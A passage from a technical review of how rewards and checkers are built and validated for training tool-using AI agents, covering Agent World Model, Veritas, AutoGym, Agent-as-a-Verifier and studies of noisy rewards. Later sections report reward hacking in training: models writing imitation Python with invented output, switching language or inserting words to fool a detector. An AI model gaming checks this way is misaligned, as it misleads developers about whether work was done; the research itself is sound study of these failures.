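The combined reward was best or tied for best in all 12 comparisons. Code alone did better than the judge alone in only four of the 12, three of them with the 8B model, although Wang and colleagues state that code alone improves on the judge alone. With the 14B model, the judge alone did better on every measure.

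Training with the combined reward improved the model in every comparison, while training with the judge alone did so in eight and with the code alone in five. On single attempts at τ²-Bench, training the 14B model with either the judge or the code alone lowered its score by 5.7 to 7.2 points.

The 8B model solved only one more of the 179 MCP-Universe tasks with the combined reward than with the judge alone. The advantage is clearer on BFCL and on single attempts at τ²-Bench, where the combined reward beat the better of the other two by 3.9 to 8.8 points. The study doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

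The code-only version also gives no partial credit, so the experiment changed more than the evidence behind the reward. Nobody had tested the code for wrong verdicts. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about state checks that people have written or reviewed, such as AppWorld's. They do show that a developer who generates thousands of checks without reviewing them should not use the checks' output directly as the reward.

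### A consistent judge can still be wrong

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had three models each judge the same 100 traces and database reports five times. The flip rate is the share of traces on which a model's five verdicts did not all agree. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but allows more than two verdicts per trace.

| Judge | Flip rate | Fleiss' kappa |
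|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 0.728 |

The test did not include GPT-5, the judge used in training. The published agreement rates imply that a single verdict differs from the same model's majority verdict about 3% of the time for GPT-5.1 and about 7% for Qwen3.5. In groups of 16 rollouts, GPT-5.1 would give roughly one inconsistent verdict in every two or three groups, and Qwen3.5 slightly more than one per group.

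Wang and colleagues conclude that their signals capture genuine task completion. But their test has no human labels and measures only how consistent each judge is across repeated runs. A judge that accepted the session with the duplicate event all five times would have a flip rate of zero for that session. The trained models' scores are better evidence that the reward is useful, although they don't show how often it is wrong.

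### Bugs, impossible tasks and more environments

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reviewed 100 of the environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They judged that these bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. A manual inspection found that 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Such bugs are to be expected, because the prompt for the tool code prohibits error handling and any validation beyond data types.

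About 4% of training rollouts ended in an environment error. Most were internal errors that the agent's behaviour triggered. A real service usually returns an error message that identifies the problem with a request, but these environments may fail without one, so the agent gets little practice in reading such messages and correcting its calls.

An environment error earns the same reward as an agent error, so GRPO can penalize the model for a bug in the environment. Excluding these rollouts from the update would avoid this. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) excludes a rollout when a model judges that the simulated user made a mistake.

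During training, the model never solved 24% to 28% of the tasks, depending on model size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging. But if the reviewers' estimates are right, about half of these unsolved tasks could be impossible. An impossible task does little harm unless the judge wrongly accepts an attempt at it.

EnvScaler, a similar collection of 191 environments built from existing tasks, appears to have a larger share of impossible tasks, which the same two reviewers put at 57.1% and 46.8%. Training on EnvScaler lowered the 8B model's BFCL score from 53.8% to 36.8% but raised its τ²-Bench score to 39.4%, above the 33.5% it reached after training on Agent World Model. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-Bench.

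Developers can find and fix many impossible tasks before training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked 500 generated websites for broken links, contradictory data and missing steps, then repaired them so that each task would have at least one workable sequence of actions. The share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%.

The 4B model's scores depended heavily on the number of training environments. Training on only 10 severely reduced its scores, probably because it overfitted. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. Limited computing power prevented training on all 1,000.

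Training in coded environments also produced better results than using simulated responses. Agent World Model trained models on the same tasks and tools but used GPT-5 to simulate the responses, much as CM2 does. The 8B model scored 52.5% on BFCL after this training, compared with 65.9% after training in the coded environments. A simulated service has no database for the checking code to read, so the reward probably differed as well.

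Most of the improvement was on short tasks. For the 8B model, BFCL accuracy rose by 26.7 points on the questions that need the fewest calls but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. On τ²-Bench, it gained 9.3 points on the simplest tasks and 4.5 points on the hardest.

### Other ways to generate the expected result

Cai and colleagues generate reference actions like those in τ-bench. A model designs the database and writes the code from tool documentation. A program then samples sequences of related tools, and a model turns each sequence into a task and fills in the arguments. Running these calls produces the expected final state, and the agent earns 1 if its final state is identical and 0 otherwise.

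This reward accepts different ways of reaching the same result but, as in PROVE, a mistake in the generated arguments would be treated as the correct answer. Even so, the trained 30B model scored 76.3% on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, compared with 26.3% for the Qwen3 thinking model of the same size.

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao et al., 2026) reverses the order for existing systems that can be reset. An agent first explores the system, and the pipeline records what the agent changed or found. A model then writes a request for that result, and an agent carries out the request from the same starting point. The pipeline accepts this second attempt if it reaches the same final state, ignoring irrelevant changes. A match proves that the result is possible, but the written request may still leave out something that the check requires.

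Yuan and colleagues check attempts in model-generated environments against a list of conditions that must all hold. If the initial database already meets the goal, the pipeline replaces the task, which would exclude cases like the unchanged routine. The team used these checks to select 16,571 successful attempts for fine-tuning, in addition to 13,824 from the existing systems. The team also used the checks to build 1,150 pairs of decisions for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. To produce each pair, the pipeline restored the environment to the same point, tried different actions and checked the result of each.

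These two stages raised a 30B model's τ²-Bench score from 52.4% to 88.2%. The score averages the retail and telecom domains, so it isn't comparable with the scores from Agent World Model. The checks were not used as the reward in a continuing reinforcement-learning run, so the model had less opportunity to learn to exploit them.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) puts more effort into testing the tools. One agent searches for real documentation, another writes the code, and a third writes unit tests that check each tool's output and its effect on the database. The code is revised until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts. An agent working in the finished environment produces the reference calls. With only 85 environments and 842 tools, *EnvFactory* improved BFCL results by up to 15%, which suggests that testing environments better may partly compensate for having fewer of them.

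*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides more information about how often generated checks are wrong. A coding agent rebuilt websites from screenshots. On average, each site cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes. For each task, a model wrote a program that queries the rebuilt site's database to get the expected answer. If the task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program sorts the listings by price.

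Four graduate students then examined 30 cases, two to a case. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the checks were correct. The most common cause was a database reset that generated different data, so the expected answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the programs finds and fixes such errors. Both percentages are rough estimates because they come from only 30 cases.

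### When the real service is closed

A company training an agent for Jira can use Agent World Model's checking method only on a replica, because it can't copy Jira's database before and after each rollout or inspect the code that enforces Jira's rules. It also can't ask a model to invent the endpoints, so someone has to build the replica from documentation, screenshots or recorded responses.

A check that is correct for the replica can still be wrong for the real service. Suppose a generated version of Jira lets an agent create a sub-task without a parent, which the real Jira rejects. A check that tests only the title and assignee would reward the call, and the agent would learn to make calls that fail on the real service. Agent World Model makes this kind of error likely by prohibiting validation beyond data types. A database constraint could still enforce the rule, but only if the generator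 included it.

Skill at using tools transfers to some extent. On MCP-Universe's real servers, the 14B model from Wang and colleagues solved 22 of 179 tasks, up from 15 before training. But they left out tasks that require a login to GitHub or Notion, the ones most similar to work in Jira. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark of real tools, Yuan and colleagues likewise used only the 89 tasks that need no external API key. Agent World Model also assumes that the user is already logged in, so its agents get no training in access control.

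There is some evidence that training on recreated websites transfers to live services. After training on copies of websites that were not in the test, Qwen3-4B's success rate on live websites rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 11.4% to 24.6%. A model judged these attempts because the researchers had no access to the sites' databases. In a separate experiment, Chae and colleagues trained agents for particular websites using only copies of those sites, and performance improved over successive rounds. However, 39 of 136 websites could not be rebuilt successfully, and screenshots can't show rules that a service applies only after it receives a request.

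A developer with a test account could use the service's own read endpoints instead of reading the database directly. For the Jira request, a program could list the sub-tasks of ABC-123 before and after the attempt and compare their assignees. It could also send the same calls to the replica and the test account to find rules that the replica lacks. The program would still miss changes that no read endpoint exposes, and the developer would have to undo every write before the next attempt.

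## Generated checkers compared with official ones: Veritas

GPT-5 wrote Agent World Model's checking functions for less than three cents each, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the functions gave the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues, who also audited τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks, measured this for Veritas, the system they developed at ByteDance. In Veritas, a coding agent writes a checker for each task. The researchers ran these checkers on attempts with known outcomes and compared their verdicts with those of the official checkers.

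The coding agent receives the task and the starting state, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts at the task. Its position is similar to that of a developer who has a request and a copy of the service but no correct answer. For τ²-bench, the checker is a Python function, so scoring a rollout needs no model.

### What Veritas adds to a coding agent

Coding agents normally find their mistakes by running tests, but an agent writing a checker has no attempts at the task to test it on. The agent may also rely on evidence the checker won't receive, or not know a rule that the task leaves unstated. Veritas uses the open-source coding agent OpenCode and addresses these problems by giving it a list of evidence, a library of rules and a set of principles.

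The list names everything the checker will receive, which for τ²-bench is the trace and the database before and after the attempt. If the database can answer a question, the checker must use that answer, even if the conversation suggests a different one. The agent must leave a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether it was met.

This mattered in the banking task mentioned earlier, where the official checker rejected an attempt that lacked the call to log the identity check. Plain OpenCode's checker accepted that attempt because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. Veritas's checker looked for a new record in the database and rejected the attempt.

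The library contains 19,603 rules in searchable files. In an airline task, Mia Kim, a silver member, wants a basic-economy ticket with her full free baggage allowance. The policy gives her one free bag, but the agent that writes the checker doesn't see the policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found no basic-economy booking in the database that included a bag, so its checker required zero bags and rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule that gives silver members two free bags in ordinary economy. It guessed correctly that basic economy allows one fewer.

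The nine principles tell the agent how to write the checker. The checker should test the results of an attempt, allow any method of reaching them, reject unsupported claims of success, and use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. The agent must also deliver a file that loads.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of mistake these principles are meant to prevent. For another banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine correct attempts in the test because they used that query.

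### Which official verdicts count as correct

Official checkers can be wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues tested them before using their verdicts as labels. They applied up to five requirements:

- The checker accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
- Deleting one of its checks changes the verdict on at least one attempt.
- If a verdict contradicts the expected outcome, a person decides whether the attempt or the checker is at fault.
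- Three runs give the same verdicts.

The researchers applied all five to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but omitted the third and fifth for Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science. The comparison used 58 tasks from τ²-bench (11 airline and 47 banking), 138 from SWE-bench Verified, 33 from Terminal-Bench and 39 from TB-Science.

This selection makes the labels more reliable, but it removed all 24 airline tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a generated checker can distinguish a proper refusal from an agent that does nothing.

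Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with κ*, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a missing verdict as an error. Suppose four of ten attempts are correct, and a checker judges eight of the ten perfectly but crashes on the other two, one correct and one wrong. Its ordinary kappa on the eight is 1, but its κ* on all ten is 0.58.

### Results with the same model in eight agents

The main comparison used GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI, in Veritas and in seven coding agents without the additions.

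| Benchmark | Veritas | Plain OpenCode | Best plain agent | Worst plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.164 (Gemini CLI) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.396 (Gemini CLI) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) | −0.043 (Terminus 2) |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | −0.201 (pi) |

If a third of the τ²-bench attempts were correct, a κ* of 0.787 would mean that about 90% of the verdicts matched. The plain agents' scores varied widely even though they all used the same model, partly because some checkers never ran. On Terminal-Bench, pi had the highest kappa of any agent on the attempts it judged, 0.671, but 67 of 189 attempts got no verdict and its κ* was only 0.048.

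Veritas scored 0.061 higher than Claude Code on τ²-bench, but this lead is uncertain because two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083. Adding Veritas's instructions to Claude Code lowered its τ²-bench score from 0.726 to 0.688. Veritas's gain of 0.224 over plain OpenCode is more convincing. Veritas used about 1.7 million input tokens, most of them cached, and 43,000 output tokens per τ²-bench task, slightly fewer than plain OpenCode.

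Removing one addition at a time shows how much they depend on each other.

| Version of Veritas | κ* on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the principles | 0.250 |
| None of them (plain OpenCode) | 0.563 |

Without the principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. Giving it extra information about evidence and rules without guidance on how strict to be was therefore worse than giving it no help. On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence list mainly helped the agent deliver a working checker. Removing it raised the number of attempts without a verdict from 15 to 46 but barely changed agreement on the rest.

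The advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the vendors' own coding agents, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it lost to OpenAI's Codex CLI. Codex CLI scored 0.720 against Veritas's 0.692 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.311 against 0.277 on Terminal-Bench, and 0.540 against 0.423 on TB-Science. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered checkers for all 11 airline tasks, but for the 47 banking tasks it delivered none with Veritas and only two with Codex CLI. Zhang and colleagues therefore give no τ²-bench score for this model.

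On Yin and colleagues' tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in pi (52.9) than in Codex CLI (26.2). The score is the percentage of correct attempts accepted plus the percentage of wrong ones rejected, minus 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of model and agent on the intended API.

### Generated checkers reject correct work

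On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions (45%). They rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of these results, because only 7 of the 189 attempts lacked one. Claude Code with the same additions accepted slightly more of the reference solutions (52%).

Official checkers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. In the checkers for Agents' Last Exam, 158 suspected faults remained after review, of which 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One likely reason is that an official checker's author usually has a reference solution and can confirm that the checker accepts it. Veritas has no reference solution, so nothing shows when the agent has misunderstood or invented a requirement.

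Yin and colleagues found the same tendency when 19 models wrote checkers for 222 tasks. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table shows averages across the models.

| What the checker examines | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or final state | 27.7% | 85.2% |
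| Code changes | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The state tasks come from τ²-bench, AppWorld and AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the correct attempts on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted only 31.0%, although the model had the best overall score.

On tool calls, by contrast, the checkers from eight of the models accepted correct attempts more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers accepted 31.1% of the attempts that researchers designed to exploit gaps in the checks.

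Checkers that rejected every attempt at a task produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. Those tasks would provide no learning signal in GRPO training.

Testing each checker on one correct attempt would expose those that accept none. In one set of 222 checkers by GPT-6 Astra, 71 accepted no correct attempt, 16 accepted some and 135 accepted all of them. If a developer discarded the 71, then 135 of the remaining 151, or 89%, would accept every correct attempt in the test. A single reference solution per task could therefore prevent much of the harm from faulty checkers, but Veritas is meant to work without one.

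The agents' own tests often missed faults in their checkers. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers by GPT-6 Astra in detail. For eight of them, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed, and for the other eight, it had never seen a correct solution pass. In one setting with high reasoning effort, on 30 of 32 τ²-bench tasks, the agent used up its 20 permitted runs of the environment before it first wrote the checker.

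### How well the τ²-bench result would carry over

The τ²-bench test gives the checker's author information that a real request may lack. The task file includes the simulated customer's instructions and the benchmark author's statement of what the task is meant to test. All the coding agents received this statement, so it doesn't favour Veritas over the others, but it could raise every score. But the test is harder than normal use in another way, because a company could give the agent its refund or baggage policy.

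The size of the rule library is also misleading, because finance and law account for 18,828 of its 19,603 rules. The other 775 come from τ²-bench itself. Of these, 77 are statements from airline tasks outside the test and 698 are titles of the bank's policy documents. The agent consults the library only when the checker will receive the trace, which among these four benchmarks happens only on τ²-bench. The ablation therefore shows that rules from the same airline and bank can help, but not that a general library would help with Jira.

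The researchers also used the 58 τ²-bench tasks to design Veritas, and they kept another 27 for a later test. The Terminal-Bench and TB-Science results are better evidence of how Veritas performs on new tasks, because the researchers started using these benchmarks after finalizing the three additions. Veritas led there too, but with much lower agreement than on τ²-bench.

For each τ²-bench task, the checker judged one agent's run, the same run without its last database write, and an attempt that did nothing. The constructed failures therefore included missing writes but no writes with slightly wrong values. A checker could reject these failures and still accept a Jira sub-task assigned to the wrong colleague.

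A Terminal-Bench task shows how constructed attempts can miss a checker's false acceptance. The agent is given six protein sequences and has to identify which cysteines (a type of amino acid) have an unnamed feature. With Qwen3.7-Plus, Veritas's checker tests only the format and whether each listed position is a cysteine. It agreed with all seven official verdicts because the wrong attempts had missing or damaged answer files. But an agent could pass by listing every cysteine without identifying the feature, and a model trained against this checker could easily learn to do so.

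Zhang and colleagues leave training a model against Veritas's checkers for future work. They measured agreement on a fixed set of attempts, so their results cannot show whether a model trained this way would find the remaining gaps in the checkers.

### AutoGym computes the answer before it writes the check

Knowing part of the answer can prevent some of these errors. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that plans a task's solution before building the environment. In one example, a procurement manager asks whether suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The plan is to select the right deliveries, calculate the share that arrived on time, and compare it with the target in the company's policy.

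AutoGym then creates the tables and adds misleading records, such as a target for a different measure. Next, it runs the planned calculation on the finished data. In the example, 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, while the target was 90%. To pass the check, a response must give a rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, the right target and the right conclusion. Because the reference answer comes from the finished data, a wrong figure in the original plan can't replace it.

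Mistakes in the data or in the choice of calculation can still get through. A published sample task asks which schools miss an 85% target for completing evaluations on time. The table lists Lincoln Heights at 84.6%, but the school's counts are 20 out of 24, or 83.3%. An agent that used the counts would report a shortfall of 1.7 points instead of 0.4. The check allows a difference of only 0.5, so it would reject this reasonable answer.

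AutoGym repairs many faulty tasks before use. In one group, it kept 280 of 350 tasks after three rounds of repair, and the share that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57% to 39%. Faults in the tasks had therefore caused much of the apparent difficulty. People also inspected every retained task to confirm that the agent could find the answer and that the criteria matched the request, so some human work still grows with the number of tasks.

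Generating a batch of 50 tasks, including the environment and checks, costs about $100 to $200, or $2 to $4 per task. Programs check fixed values and state changes, but language models judge open-ended answers and the agent's method. A low score for the method can reduce the reward for a correct answer.

The main evaluation measured the difficulty and quality of the tasks, not how often the checks were wrong, so its results can't be compared directly with Veritas's κ*. Noronha and colleagues also trained an 8B model with GRPO for 500 steps on 600 generated instruction-following tasks. They report a clear learning signal but leave larger training runs to future work.

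### Agent-as-a-Verifier gathers evidence after the attempt

A checker written in advance can't adapt to an unexpected but correct solution. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models to investigate each attempt after it ends. One model derives the requirements from the task without seeing the attempt. Other models propose checks, run them in a copy of the environment as the attempt left it, and review the evidence. Fixed code combines the results into a verdict, and a check that fails to run never counts as evidence of success.

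Sun and colleagues tested this on five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. In 36 of the tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of those 36. A judge that used the same model but read only the trace did so in 24.

The scoring may favour the new system because it counts a tie for first place as a success if any tied attempt passed, and five possible verdicts produce ties more easily than a numerical score. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 successes involved ties.

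In two tasks, the system accepted a wrong attempt because it treated the agent's own output as the standard. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. One of these attempts was a video program, rejected for importing Python's standard `sys` module, which the task had not named. In the remaining two tasks, the system could not run the decisive checks.

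Veritas also found an error that the official tests had missed. The task was to calculate a matrix's dominant eigenvector faster than a reference program. After testing 4,083 matrices, it found one for which the solution broke the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, but the matrix contained both values near 10^23 and values below 1, so the failure could equally be an ordinary numerical bug.

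Each investigation took tens of minutes, while generating a rollout took about three. At 20 minutes per investigation, one pass through 2,000 tasks with eight rollouts each would take about 5,300 hours to check, although many investigations could run in parallel. A developer could instead use the method on a small sample of rollouts to look for a faster generated checker's mistakes before continuing training.

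## What reward errors do during training: injected noise and Qwen's coding agents

The Veritas study did not train a model, but other researchers have studied how wrong verdicts affect training. Most took tasks with a reliable checker, deliberately added errors to the reward, and used the original checker to measure the result. Their experiments, which involve mathematics or code rather than API calls, suggest that the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number.

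### How random errors weaken the signal

Let *a* be the false accept rate and *b* the false reject rate. Suppose the errors are random, so that only the true outcome of an attempt affects the chance of a wrong verdict. A correct attempt then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong attempt earns it with probability *a*. The difference in expected reward is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

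A perfect checker gives a difference of 1. When the difference is zero, the checker rewards correct and wrong attempts equally often, so on average the model learns nothing. A checker that accepts 30% of all attempts at random has a difference of zero, because *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.7. When the difference is below zero, the checker rewards wrong attempts more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

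Take a hard task on which 10% of attempts are correct, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.30. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker gives these verdicts:

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong attempts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All attempts | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The checker rewards 11.5% of the attempts, and about 39% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The model can still learn, because 1 − a − b is 0.65 and a correct attempt is 14 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one.

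However, the model will learn more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts differ by (1 − a − b) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this is 0.65 / 0.319, or 2.04, compared with 3.33 for a perfect checker, so each update moves the model about 61% as far.

If we swap the two error rates, 1 − a − b is still 0.65, but 74% of the rewards go to failed attempts, and each update moves the model 41% as far as it would with error-free rewards. False acceptances do more damage than false rejections at the same rate on a hard task, because most attempts are wrong. On a task that the model solves 90% of the time, false rejections do more damage.

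When groups are small, the checker may also reward attempts in a group that has no correct ones. This happens in about 14% of groups of eight on this hard task, and training on such a group reinforces only failures, as in the earlier four-rollout example.

The average rates that Yin and colleagues measured for generated checkers would give a difference of 0.65 for tool calls, but only 0.13 for interactions or final state. But those errors weren't random, since many of the checkers rejected every attempt at a task.

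*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that the difference a judge measures between two models' success rates is the true difference multiplied by the same factor, 1 − a − b. If training raises the success rate in the example from 10% to 20%, the share of rewarded attempts rises only from 11.5% to 18%.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues also derive how the probability *p* of a wrong attempt changes over a whole run. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the rate of change is

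dp/dt = −η × (1 − a − b) / σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Only 1 − a − b can change the sign. As long as it is positive, errors slow the training but do not alter where it ends. If it is 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps. If the model never produces a correct attempt, *p* is 1 and stays there whatever the checker does.

False rejections especially slow the last part of training. They make the remaining error shrink in proportion to 1/t rather than 1/t², where *t* is the number of steps, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. This happens because once nearly all attempts are correct, most of the zero rewards in a group are false rejections, and the few real failures are hard to distinguish from them.

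To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code and corrupted the reward at different rates. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when 1 − a − b was above zero and fell when it was below.

Other results are consistent with this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues in which training tolerated random flips of up to 40% of the labels with little loss. With 40% flipped in both directions, correct answers are still rewarded 60% of the time and wrong answers 40%, a difference of 0.2. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a lower figure of 15% from Plesner and colleagues, which leaves a difference of 0.7.

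If a developer knows the error rates, a formula can remove the bias. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward *r* with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b),

whose expected value equals the true reward. GRPO would undo this correction, because its normalization cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The corrected values therefore have to enter the update after that step. A second version of the method needs only the false reject rate, which is easier to estimate. With injected rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 on mathematics problems, both versions came close to training with clean rewards for the Qwen and Llama models.

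### Errors that follow a pattern

Real checkers seldom make random errors. For example, the Jira check that rejects a numeric parent id does so every time. Cai and colleagues tested errors closer to this by setting the false reject rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false accept rate of 20% throughout. The software computed each verdict from the problem and the text of the solution, so identical solutions to the same problem always got the same verdict.

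Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Under the random-error theory, the model should have improved slowly, because 1 − a − b never fell below 0.35. With one correction the average rose to 31.2%, and with the other it rose to 31.9%. Both corrections also change how GRPO scales its updates, so part of the gain may come from that change.

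Egashira and colleagues examined patterned errors more systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached 90% with a perfect checker. They then added one error at a time to the checker and tracked the true success rate.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true success |
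|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% | Delay, then a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Delay, then a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapse to near zero |

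The models could avoid the false rejections. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that caused errors in the language-detection software. Both models' arithmetic then improved.

This escape is harmless only if the new behaviour is also correct. For example, the type error in the Jira ticket reward could have taught a model to violate the schema. If a checker rejects every correct attempt at a task, the model has no escape and learns nothing from that task.

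False acceptances were worse. The checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. The checker that looked for "python" did more damage because the models wrote imitation Python code, invented its output and stopped doing the arithmetic, rather than just adding the word to a good answer.

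To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average true advantage of the attempts that contain it. It is positive if those attempts tend to be better than the others in their group. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases:

- Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse.
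- Phrases with a positive one, whether common or rare, tended to cause a plateau.
- Rare phrases with a negative one became rarer and did little harm.

A checker for the Jira request that doesn't check the assignee would probably cause a plateau, since the model still has to create a sub-task under the right parent. A checker that accepted any attempt ending in a confident confirmation could cause a collapse, because writing the confirmation is easier than doing the work.

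The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those above the true value or only those below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it produced a worse final result, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who chose between the two checkers by their error rates on a fixed set of attempts would therefore have chosen the one that trained worse models.

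Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. This gives some support to combining a fast check with a slow investigation such as *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. That system also makes mistakes, so it would help less than the perfect checker did.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors, while Zhang studied false acceptances that already existed in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks with either the MBPP or the MBPP+ tests as the reward, for 400 steps and with five random seeds, and published the analysis plan in advance.

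The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The share of false acceptances did not grow during training, even in a follow-up with twice as many steps. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes rather than taught the model to exploit the tests.

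The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. In two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

The effect may have been mild because the gaps were scattered. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task gets no reward on the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every task, so every task reinforced the same habit. If so, one gap in a matching rule shared by 300 endpoints could be more dangerous than separate gaps in 300 hand-written checkers, although it would be easier to repair. Zhang's experiment does not test this explanation, and its models were small.

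Zhang also offers a low-compute test that developers could adapt to APIs. Before training, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and a program counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could run a fast trace check and a stricter state check on a few attempts per task, then inspect the tasks where the two checks disagree.

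### Rule-based and model-based checkers in training

Rules tend to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers a rule rejected were correct. They also cite tests in which judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

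In their own experiment, the researchers used both as training rewards. In a third condition, a small judge rechecked the answers that the rule had rejected. In a fourth, the researchers used these rechecks to estimate the rule's false reject rate and corrected the training updates for it. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge | Rule with rechecks | Rechecks and correction |
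|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

All four models scored higher when trained with the rule's rewards than with the judge's, and Llama scored lower after training with the judge than before. Having the judge recheck answers the rule had rejected helped only one model, possibly because the judge accepted wrong answers along with correct ones. All six benchmarks have fixed answers, so some of the rule's advantage may come from the models learning to write answers in a form that such rules accept.

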